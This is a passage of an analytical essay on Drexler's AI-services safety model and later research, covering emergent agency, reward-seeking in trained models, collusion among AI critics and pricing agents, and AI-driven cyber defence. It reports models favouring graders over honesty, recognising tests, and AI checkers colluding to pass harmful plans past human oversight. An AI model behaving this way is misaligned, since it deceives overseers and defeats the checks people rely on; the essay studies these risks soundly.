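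1.12ⁿ ÷ (1.10ⁿ + 1.12ⁿ)

The second variant's share of the combined budget is about 71% after 50 rounds and 97% after 200. The first variant loses share without failing at anything, because its budget grows more slowly. After 50 rounds, its budget is 117 times its starting size, while the second variant's is 289 times.

Neither variant aims to gain a larger share or has any information about the other. Yet the average return on the pool's money rises from 11% to 11.4% after 50 rounds and to nearly 12% after 200. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the pool was trying to improve its returns.

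A tax would expose the mistake. If a government takes three percentage points of the second variant's return, leaving 9%, that variant's share starts to fall, and nothing in the system acts to prevent this. An agent that wanted higher returns might have foreseen the tax and hidden its profits.

The difference is smaller with a thousand variants. A few may happen to book their profits where the tax doesn't apply, and they would take over just as the 12% variant did. Selection finds the loophole by trial and error once the tax exists, whereas a planner can look for it beforehand. People would therefore usually get more warning from a tropism, unless each round lasts only a few milliseconds.

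The result also depends on constant returns and full reinvestment. If the second variant's owner withdrew two percentage points of the return each round, the shares would not change. Whether the drift is harmful depends on where the extra two points come from. If they come from skipping safety checks, the process fills the market with services that skip them, but few people would mind if a service with better forecasts ended up with 97% of the money.

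### A diagram of linked services

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to formalize the services model. A causal influence diagram shows which variables affect which others. Squares stand for decisions, and diamonds stand for the quantities a decision-maker is trying to increase. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what information is available for each decision.

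In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the services model, each service has its own decision and utility, and one service's output can become another's input. One might supply a model of the world, another might plan, and a third might decide. Everitt and colleagues observed that such services could be very competent together even though each has limited resources and a short-term goal.

The paper's treatment of forecasting suggests how a connection could change a service's incentives. A system that forecasts share prices has no incentive to influence the world if its forecasts can't affect the outcomes developers score it against. But if people trade on its forecasts before the developers record the outcome, a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will soon be worthless. The prediction drives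 the company into bankruptcy, and the system earns full reward.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, and a 90% chance if it predicts failure. A prediction of survival is right 80% of the time and a prediction of failure 90% of the time, so the system gets a better score by predicting failure, which makes the company much more likely to fail. One firm could build the forecaster and another could build a trading service that acts on its predictions, without either firm intending to create this feedback loop.

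Drexler's separation between building a system and using it offers some protection. Everitt and colleagues noted that if the outcomes in a system's training didn't depend on its answers, the system keeps acting as if they don't after its release. The loop can return, though, if developers train each new version on what happened while customers used the last one, much as Drexler wanted carmakers to do with their fleets' driving experience. One remedy is to score the forecaster by what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. Developers could approximate this by withholding some forecasts and training only on those.

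Diagrams like these can reveal a single service's incentives. They are less suited to revealing emergent agency, because whoever draws the diagram has to decide in advance which parts are agents and what goal each one has. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that although the services model can be seen as a collection of agents, the overall system "does not naturally fit into this view".

In *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (2020), the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík suggested that little research had followed Drexler's report because its concepts of tasks and services were hard to formalize. He proposed a simpler way to model systems of human and AI services and listed research problems. The paper was mainly a research agenda, and it did not settle when a system of services becomes an agent.

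### Turning the box inside out

Jan Kulveit, who later worked on gradual disempowerment, proposed the "box inversion hypothesis", which says that the two main pictures of AI risk have the same underlying structure and that problems in one correspond to problems in the other. In the older picture, people put a superintelligent machine in a box and worry that it will get out. In the services picture, the powerful optimization is already outside, spread through companies and markets, and people need something like a box around themselves.

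The name refers to an operation in geometry that swaps the inside of a circle with the outside. For a circle of radius *R*, it moves a point at distance *r* from the centre to a distance of

*R*² ÷ *r*

Points near the centre end up far away, and points on the circle stay where they are. The idea might apply to AI in the case of a guard who must read a boxed machine's messages without being manipulated. Turned inside out, the guard's problem becomes that of a population that must live among persuasive AI systems and still make up its own mind.

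If the hypothesis is right, research on either picture could help with the other, and it would matter less which picture is accurate. But a correspondence between two lists of problems doesn't prove that the systems behave alike. Kulveit's picture of a marginalized humanity doesn't require the economy outside the box to have a will, and the geometric analogy doesn't imply that it would have one.

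### An economy that no longer needs people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a post from March 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described how this kind of drift could lead to human extinction. He imagined companies adopting AI tools that can do the work of managers. Companies that fully automate outcompete the rest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually this "production web" can make everything it needs without human help.

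For a while, many people get richer. The companies' dealings become too fast and complicated for outsiders to follow, and boards and regulators can't agree on whether anything is wrong. Meanwhile, the companies deplete things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

Critch attributed this to a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues regardless of which agents carry it out. If one company refuses to automate its management, another takes its customers. Removing the worst offender would achieve little for the same reason. Critch's account fills in much of what Drexler left out when he listed resource acquisition as a tropism. It explains how the drift could become lethal and why individual companies can't stop it.

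Paul Christiano, whose own stories of failure had appeared two years earlier, thought Critch's story depended on misaligned AI. He argued that if the systems running these companies were trying to help the people they worked for, they would warn those people of the danger and help them address it.

The objection is strong if the people who are warned can act together. A lone shareholder who learns that the air is deteriorating can sell her shares, but the company will still have customers and competitors. A government could ban whatever is damaging the air, as governments have banned other pollutants, and it would have excellent AI advice on how to do so. Critch's story therefore ends in extinction only if governments fail too, either because they compete with one another or because they have come to depend on the companies. Such failures are possible, but they would have to persist while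 the danger became increasingly obvious.

### Groups of agents as the object of study

By 2025, researchers were studying collections of AI agents as a separate subject. In February, Lewis Hammond and many co-authors published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They divided failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and described seven risk factors, including selection pressures, network effects and emergent agency.

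Their discussion of emergent agency distinguishes new capabilities from new goals. A group of AI agents might run a business that none of its members could run alone, yet have no goals beyond the tasks its owner assigned. Another group might be no more capable than its members but drift toward a goal that none of them has. The older argument about AGI agents requires a system that has open-ended goals and is very good at achieving them. Evidence that a group can outperform its members therefore supports only the claim about capability.

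*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, concentrates on the capabilities of combined agents. They argued that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork", in which agents with complementary skills coordinate to do what no single agent can. Drexler's pool of services was similar, but he had presented it as reassuring. Tomašev and colleagues thought a patchwork needed its own safeguards, because most safety research tests and trains systems one at a time.

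They proposed running agents in controlled markets with limited connections to the rest of the economy. Rules would govern the agents' transactions, auditors could trace what happened, and agents would acquire reputations. This would address the problem of the missing developer, because whoever runs the market could watch for patterns that no individual firm would see. But it works only if somebody can keep most agents inside such markets, and firms may prefer the wider choice of partners outside.

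### What groups of agents have done in experiments

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment on group behaviour in *Science Advances* in May 2025. They formed groups of 24 to 200 agents, each running on a language model. In every round, they paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a shared list. Agents gained points if they chose the same name as their partner and lost points if they didn't. The agents could remember only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group.

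The groups settled on shared names anyway. Some names tended to win even when individual agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference for them, so the bias came from the interactions. If enough agents always chose a different name, they could also make the whole group switch to it, and the number needed was small.

This is a laboratory version of a tropism. Every agent had a local reason to match its partner, and the group arrived at a convention that no agent had planned. The result also shows a weakness in testing components separately, since someone who examined each agent on its own would have found no bias and might have approved the whole group. But the names were arbitrary, the experimenters chose to award the points, and there was no sign that any group would defend its convention against an attempt to change it.

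In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (October 2025), Christoph Riedl examined when a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individual agents. He had agents guess numbers that were supposed to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk to one another and learned little more than whether the group's total was too high or too low. Riedl then measured whether the guesses taken together carried information about what would happen next that the separate guesses did not.

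In the basic version, the agents' behaviour was linked over time, but they showed little useful coordination. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents developed stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, they began to complement one another in ways that served the group's goal.

An ordinary instruction was enough to make the group more integrated, so a developer could easily do the same to get better results. The goal still came from the experimenter and ended with the game. Neither experiment produced the kind of emergent agency that worried Drexler, because no group pursued a goal of its own or resisted interference.

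### Goals that form inside one service

A goal might also form inside a single trained component. This would be a separate failure, because the way the services were connected would not have caused it, and careful design of the wider system might not prevent it.

In a section on reinforcement learning, Drexler argued that such systems "are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". He distinguished the developers, the training system and the agent that training produces. The training system gives rewards rather than receiving them. The agent needn't value the rewards either, because they are signals the training system uses to change it. As an example, he cited agents that learn to play several Atari games. Scores from different games aren't comparable, so researchers have to keep adjusting them to make training work, which would be strange if the agent valued the scores for their own sake.

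That was a fair correction to people who treated reward and utility as the same thing. It shows that a trained agent need not seek reward, but it doesn't rule out training producing one that does.

Part of the answer lies in how selection works during training. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the two variants, and an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution covers both. If nothing else changes the trait, the change in its average level over one round is

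Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the growth factor of each member of the population, *w̄* is the average growth factor and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. In the reinvestment example, *z* is 1 for money that belongs to the second variant and 0 for the rest. The covariance in the first round is 0.005 and the average growth factor is 1.11, so the second variant's share rises by about 0.45 percentage points, from 50% to 50.45%.

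The trait can spread without causing the growth. Suppose the second variant earns more because it forecasts better, and it also happens to keep its customers' data forever. The share of money controlled by services that keep data forever then rises to 71% after 50 rounds, even though keeping the data earns nothing.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small artificial model. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above their average. Reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, not on a separate trait that was correlated with quality. The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with quality. Traits spread when that association was positive and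 declined when it was negative.

This complicates Drexler's claim that optimization removes whatever a task doesn't need. Training can make a useless trait more common if the trait doesn't hurt performance and tends to occur in systems that perform well. A developer who checks the reward function for bad incentives would find nothing wrong.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models seek reward. They define a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model pursuing a high score behaves identically to one pursuing its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

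The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and measured the difference in behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize the situation as a test.

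They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
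|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. Most of the change therefore came when it learned that the grader wanted honesty and became more honest. This suggests that the good behaviour depended on a belief about the grader and could disappear if that belief did.

A test of coding style gave similar results. Across 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

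These results go against the broad reading of Drexler's section, since the trained product can come to care about the grader, but they don't refute his narrower point that the training system itself has no such aim. They fall well short of showing an AGI agent. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation, and they can't tell with their method whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. By the argument for instrumental convergence, a model that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to seek power after the task ends, whereas a model that pleases graders so that nobody will modify it has a goal that extends beyond the task.

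Even the bounded kind would weaken one of the model's main safeguards. Drexler relied on testers to examine a finished product before customers use it. A reward-seeking system would treat a safety test as another grader, so a good result may show only that the system has worked out what the testers want. Højmark and colleagues encountered a version of this when some models recognized their experiment as a test of reward-seeking and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score well.

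The effect may not be general. The LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking wherever developers use it.

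One possible explanation for such differences is how varied the training is. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it takes for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

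Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about such changes, because these arguments have so far been mostly qualitative.

If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, that supports Drexler's preference for narrow components, because a system that learns only to translate has little use for a general habit of studying graders. But it also counts against the way companies now build many of their services. They train one general-purpose model on many kinds of tasks, then use it for translation, programming and customer support. Each job can still be bounded, but a habit the model picked up in training could appear in all of them.

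## From 2022: can many AI systems be used to guard against dangerous ones?

Drexler's case that people can avoid catastrophe depends on AI services guarding against dangerous AI. He wants some services to criticize the plans of others, and security services to contain the agents that people build on purpose. But when companies use one general-purpose model for many jobs, one of those jobs may be to check the others. A flaw learned in training could then appear both in the system that writes a plan and in the system that checks it.

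AI systems that are meant to check one another could defeat both aims by colluding against the people who rely on them. Many writers on AI risk expected very capable systems to do this, which would make a hundred untrustworthy advisers no safer than one. Drexler answered them in his 2019 report and again in a 2022 forum post, where he complained that he had still seen no explicit argument that collusion would be robust. He had his own idea much earlier. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990.

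### What makes collusion easy or hard

Drexler assumes, pessimistically, that any of the systems might have reasons to deceive people, and asks which conditions would help them do it together. He lists five conditions that help and five that hinder, and argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the ones that hinder.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What a developer can do |
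|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
| Defectors | The plot survives some refusals | One refusal ruins it | Use varied critics, any of which can expose a false answer |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict | Set proposers and critics against each other |
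| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each acts once, mostly unobserved | Use fixed copies with no memory of earlier questions |
| Common knowledge | They all know that these conditions hold | They lack such knowledge | Give each system only the information its task needs |

The 2022 post added a sixth condition, whether the systems can communicate freely.

Drexler also considers systems so intelligent that they could infer each other's existence from almost no information and decide to collude without communicating. He argues that such systems would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including critics tasked with exposing them, and would see that colluding was risky.

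One reader of the 2022 post objected that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. The second row of the table explains why this seems to contradict the first. Larger numbers protect people only if the plotters need nearly everyone to join. A coup can succeed even if some of the circle stay loyal, so each additional member is another possible recruit.

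### Ten critics

Suppose ten critics review a dangerous plan, and each would collude with probability 0.9. If their choices are independent, the probability that all ten collude is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each critic independently has a 90% chance of colluding, the plan gets past 10 critics about 35% of the time and past 50 critics about 0.5% of the time. But if the critics' choices are fully correlated, so that either all of them collude or none does, the plan gets through 90% of the time however many critics there are.

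The 35% also assumes that one objection is enough to stop the plan. If a majority vote decides and the critics are independent, six colluders are enough to pass the plan, and it gets through 99.8% of the time. But if any critic can block a plan, and each honest critic wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, ten independent critics will together block 40% of good plans. People will then be tempted to overrule lone objectors, which would help a colluding majority.

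Real critics would probably fall somewhere between independence and full correlation. As a rough model, let *s* be the probability that a shared flaw makes all the critics act alike. The chance that all *n* of them collude is then

*s* × 0.9 + (1 − *s*) × 0.9ⁿ

If *s* is 0.5, ten critics all collude 62% of the time, and 50 critics all collude 45% of the time. Adding more critics can't bring the figure below 45%, because it doesn't remove the shared flaw. A developer would gain more from making the critics different from each other than from adding more of them.

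### One model in several roles

Critics built on the same model are the obvious example of a high *s*. They were trained in the same way on the same data, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. A commenter on the 2022 post thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it, because a system has little reason to betray an exact copy of itself.

Drexler agreed that copies collude in a trivial sense, because they give the same deceptive answer to the same question. He wanted designers to count any number of copies as a single source of information. He thought some precautions would work even on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything they have learned since training, and they can't time their actions together if they have no shared clock. Testers can also rerun a saved copy many times under slightly different conditions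 and look for inconsistent answers. But he mostly wanted critics that were not copies, and in 2023 he suggested that developers could diversify language models by training them further and giving them different instructions.

Further training may remove a shared flaw because it changes the model itself, which different instructions do not do. A model told to act as a hostile auditor may criticize more sharply and still overlook whatever its training taught it to overlook. Drexler's reply is therefore sound advice for a careful developer, who can pay for critics from different companies with different training data. It is less comforting as a forecast of what developers will do, because using one model in ten roles is cheaper.

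Drexler claimed only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute him. But his claim leaves open how many developers would choose an arrangement that works.

### What the conspirators would gain

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the 2022 post with the standard objection that if twenty entities much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to think people could prevent it. Such entities, he argued, could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those they expected to reciprocate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* outlines a related argument, that bad reasoners go wrong in different ways and become more alike as they improve. If so, the diversity that Drexler counts on would shrink as the systems improved. The essay treats this argument as plausible but unnecessary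 to its case for an alliance.

Whether joining a plot is worthwhile for a system depends on what it wants. Suppose *n* systems would share control of the world equally if their plot succeeded, and *q* is the chance that none of the others reports the plot. A system that joins then has an expected share of *q*/*n*. With twenty systems, each 90% likely to stay silent, *q* is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and the expected share is less than 1%. If the systems can predict each other perfectly, *q* is 1 and the expected share is 5%.

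A system with open-ended goals might join a plot for five per cent of the world, since that may still be more than people could offer it to inform. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against a panel of such systems. But a critic whose only goal is a good score for today's answer has no use for a share of the world, so a small reward for honesty would be enough. Drexler meant his argument to cover systems with bad goals too, but it works much better for services with bounded goals.

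### What pricing programs have done

Experiments on pricing programs show that AI systems can collude without communicating. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and two colleagues published simulations in the *American Economic Review* in which programs learned by trial and error to set prices for competing products. The programs could see past prices but could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. They settled on prices well above the competitive level.

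The economists measured the result as a share of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned, so 0% means full competition and 100% means a monopoly. Two programs reached about 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting. Programs that gave no weight to future profits set much more competitive prices.

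Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported similar behaviour in 2024 with pricing agents that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Both sellers used the same model, with instructions to pursue long-run profit and no mention of collusion. The agents kept prices above the competitive level, and seemingly minor changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

These results fit Drexler's table quite well. The sellers were few and similar, met repeatedly, and could see what the others had done. Adding sellers helped, as he would expect, but four programs still kept more than half of a cartel's extra profit. Someone who builds a panel of critics can erase their memories and hide their answers from one another. But in a market, sellers have to show their prices to customers, and so usually to rivals too, and no designer controls the whole market.

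Colluding on prices is also easier than the kind of collusion that worries Yudkowsky. The programs only had to find a profitable pattern and stick to it, whereas colluding critics would have to pass off a harmful plan as a good one while people were looking for deception. The experiments are therefore good evidence that collusion can happen without a conversation or a plot, but only weak evidence about whether it would survive determined efforts to break it up.

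### Capability is not dominance

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that people could keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asked how anyone would use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to design and help build defences before the stronger ones arrived.

His argument for this begins by distinguishing "supercapabilities" from Bostrom's "superpowers". Bostrom described superpowers in six fields: improving intelligence, producing wealth, developing technology, planning strategy, manipulating people and hacking. He defined an agent as having a superpower only if it is substantially better in that field than the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time. Drexler introduced the word "supercapabilities" for abilities that only need to be enormous by present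 standards. A program that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability, but it might achieve very little against computers that equally capable programs had spent years making secure.

He thought such rivals would exist because AI is software. Anyone who can build one very capable system can train and run others at the same level, and some of those could monitor the first. He found it hard to imagine a single system with more ability than all other AI combined.

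Drexler pictures the preparations in four parts:

1. AI services compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The organizers bias the simulations in the attackers' favour, so that a defence has to work with a wide margin.
2. Governments or other bodies deploy the winning defences in advance, with far more equipment than any attacker is likely to have.
3. Surveillance sets an upper limit on the physical capabilities that untrustworthy groups could have acquired.
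4. The security services stop threats as they appear, with the mildest restrictions that will work.

He preferred this to the familiar proposal of one benevolent AGI agent that runs the world. He thought nobody could define human values in a way that most people would accept, and that powerful states would attack any group that seemed about to take control. He also hoped that strong security would let people live under a common law with AI systems that deserve moral treatment, without stunting or enslaving those systems.

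### What the defence takes for granted

The argument shows how a prepared world could be safe from a dangerous agent, but a good deal has to go right for the world to become prepared:

- Capable services have to arrive well before dangerous agents, which Wei Dai had doubted in 2019.
- Nobody can attack or sabotage the preparations while they are incomplete.
- Defence has to be physically possible against every serious kind of attack, given enough resources.
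- Powerful governments have to agree on what to build, or at least not fight over it.
- Whoever runs the security services has to be trustworthy.
- The services themselves have to work, and must not collude.

Drexler sets the political questions aside, "bracketing" people's perceptions, preferences and objectives, and admits that the analysis raises more questions than it can explore. But he does address resources, arguing that a civilization that took the danger seriously could spend enormous sums on defence, while a newly built agent would start with very little.

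That answer makes the fifth assumption harder to satisfy. Drexler says that security services could have "arbitrarily large advantages" in intelligence gathering, planning and equipment. Anyone who alone commanded such services would have a superpower by Bostrom's definition, and might be able to keep it forever. Even services that are "impartial", as Drexler calls them, can enforce a dictator's rules. Control could therefore be lost permanently without any AI system having goals of its own. Dividing the services among several states would reduce the danger of a single tyrant, but would bring back the problem of getting those states to agree.

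### Would there be a warning?

Preparation is easier if people know what to prepare for. Drexler expected small failures to come before large ones, as had already happened in machine vision. Programs made mistakes with handwritten digits, then with photographs, and only later in self-driving cars. He also expected researchers to seek out surprises. When a program playing the Atari game Breakout learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks, where it bounced around and destroyed many of them, people were delighted and studied its success.

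How much warning this gives depends on how common small failures are relative to large ones. If failures that do at least ten times as much damage are ten times as rare, people can expect about 1,000 failures costing at least $1 million for every one costing at least $1 billion. If each tenfold increase in damage only halves the frequency, they can expect about eight. The calculation also assumes that large failures have the same causes as small ones. Collusion may be an exception because systems too weak to deceive their testers would get caught, and a later generation might succeed at its first serious attempt.

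Drexler writes that developers will study, avoid or tolerate odd failures, "but not ignore" them. This describes engineering fairly, but tolerating a failure gives little protection against the next one. Software companies have known for decades that their products contain security flaws, and have often tolerated them because fixing them was expensive.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software security is the closest thing so far to a test of the defence argument. Drexler pointed out in 2019 that a practical operating system could already be mathematically proven secure. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) predicted that provably secure software would be the first important defensive capability to arrive, because AI was already becoming good at programming and proving theorems. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes models that write code together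 with a proof that a computer can check.

AI has become good at finding software flaws. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), seven teams in a contest held by DARPA, a US military research agency, found 54 new vulnerabilities in a target system with four hours of computing. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 flaws in a few months. By May 2026, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) described a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting. The essay attributes this to systems designed for a human pace of thought, and says adapting them will be hard.

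Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if users install a repair before an attacker finds the same flaw. AI also speeds up the attacker's search, so flaws have to be repaired faster.

Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, compares the near future to the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused most incidents. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to escape the SQL Slammer worm while staff patched the flaw it used. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. A machine that finds flaws faster would not have solved the bank's problem, which was installing the patch.

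Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* takes a deliberately optimistic view, in which AI gets better at both finding and patching flaws and writes much software on demand. New programs could then be far more secure than old ones, but hospitals, banks and power companies would still have to replace their existing software. A proof that a program is secure also covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

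As Drexler expected, very capable AI services arrived before any agent was able to take over the world, and people are using them for defence. The record so far gives less support to the assumption that defenders will be ready in time, because AI models are already exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

### Defence in the middle of an arms race

Drexler writes much more about politics in his later essays, which he has collected since 2024 in *AI Prospects*. In the first of his 2025 essays, he argues that guaranteeing that a superintelligent system behaves well would not be enough for safety, because the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. He concludes, "Stable AI safety requires stable defense."

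Drexler's essay on arms races describes a route to catastrophe that the 2019 report lacked, and it doesn't require any AI system to have goals of its own. He argues that states can't be confident of winning an AI race, because they don't know what AI will be able to do next year or what their rivals have already built or stolen. But certainty could be worse, because a state convinced it was about to lose might see its own survival at stake and use nuclear weapons. It might, for example, explode one high above the ocean near its rival, to destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the rival would not escalate. Drexler writes that the prospect of confidence in winning "could itself create existential risk".

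In the same essay, Drexler lists defensive capabilities in the order he expects them to arrive. Secure software comes first, followed by ways for states to inspect one another without revealing everything, then much greater manufacturing capacity and the rapid deployment of new systems. Large numbers of weapons that are verifiably useful only for defence come last, because they depend on all the rest. States would therefore spend most of the transition without them. In 2019 Drexler had assumed that preparation would be unopposed. He now describes a "late pivot", in which rivals race until the danger is plain and then switch to defence, using the factories and skills they have built up.

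In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) uses a payoff table to explain why rivals might agree to do this. Each pair lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B seeks shared security | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks shared security | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler argues that winning is worth only slightly more than cooperating, because he expects AI to make everyone vastly richer. Suppose each doubling of a country's wealth is worth the same to it. A country that becomes 1,000 times richer gains about ten doublings. If it also takes most of its rival's share and becomes 1,800 times richer, it gains fewer than eleven. Drexler concedes that this may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy.

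He says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. By his numbers, though, each side does better by seeking domination. If the rival cooperates, seeking domination yields 100 instead of 95. If the rival also seeks domination, doing the same gives an even chance of 100 or −100, which averages 0, while cooperating gives a certain −100.

Inspection can change this. Let *d* be the chance that a state detects its rival's attempt at domination early enough to turn it into an even race, worth 0 to each side. A state that believes its rival will cooperate with probability *p* should then cooperate too if

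*p* > (1 − *d*) ÷ 0.95

With no chance of detection, even complete trust is not enough. With a 10% chance of detection, the state has to be about 95% sure of its rival, and with a 90% chance it has to be only about 11% sure. Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust that rivals lack, which is a strength of Drexler's later proposals. But both sides have to accept the inspectors first, probably while each still hopes to win.

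Drexler identifies three obstacles: ignorance of what AI-based defence could do, military institutions organized around winning, and fear that a rival will exploit any concession. He proposes that a state which understands the benefits should press its rival to cooperate, mainly by warning of the dangers they both face. The rival may find it hard to tell such pressure from an attempt to gain an advantage.

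He is also franker in these essays about what the defence might look like. He suggests that AI could prevent an engineered pandemic by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and intervening before anyone made a dangerous organism. He acknowledges that this "immediately suggests dystopian prospects", and proposes limiting what the monitors can reveal, for instance by removing private details automatically and requiring several parties to approve each search. Such rules would make abuse harder as long as the parties stayed independent and nobody could change the rules alone. According to a summary posted with *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide to his work, he has not sufficiently explored how economic power will concentrate or how a world with such capable AI could fail.

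## From 2023: general-purpose language models and the misuse of services open to anyone

Defence is easier if most AI services can't do much harm, whoever uses them. In 2019 Drexler had reason to expect that most couldn't. He accepted that people might never understand how a trained network stores what it has learned, but he thought they could still know roughly what it was able to do, because abilities far from its task would be "reliably absent". A translation program, for example, would not be able to steer a vehicle.

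He argued partly that a system can't use facts that never reached it, either in training or afterwards. It may infer some of what is missing, but only within limits. Someone who knew physics but no language, for example, couldn't work out the text of a Wikipedia article. He also repeated his point that optimization removes abilities a task doesn't need, because they use resources. A criminal who got hold of a translation service could therefore use it only to translate.

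OpenAI published its work on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, about a month after Drexler's report came out. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 could translate, write programs, explain chemistry and draft a contract. A single model did all these jobs, so every copy had all the abilities, including a copy used only to answer questions about late parcels.

### Why efficient training kept the extra abilities

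Drexler's point about information offers little protection against a model trained on a large part of the public internet, because that data leaves little out. His point about cost also fails, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, offered an explanation in 2023. He had understood the report to describe developers training a separate model for every task in the economy, each with as little computing as the task allows. He pointed out that this becomes extremely wasteful once good performance requires an enormous training run.

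In his example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to a task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

Drexler had considered the cost of one product at a time, and in a single product an unused ability adds expense without any benefit. But when thousands of products share a training run, removing the ability costs extra. Suppose a firm pays $500,000 to build and test a stripped-down model for customer service, and saves a tenth of a cent on each request. It needs 500 million requests to break even, and most firms will never have that many. Barnett still expected some specialization, since big general models are expensive to run. He expected more of it in jobs like translation than in running a company.

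Skills also overlap more than Drexler's examples suggest. He had said that a first-rate translator would have to understand chemistry and human motives. In 2019 he could treat that knowledge as harmless, because a translation program accepted only requests to translate. A language model takes requests as ordinary text, so a person can learn the chemistry by asking.

### What each side conceded

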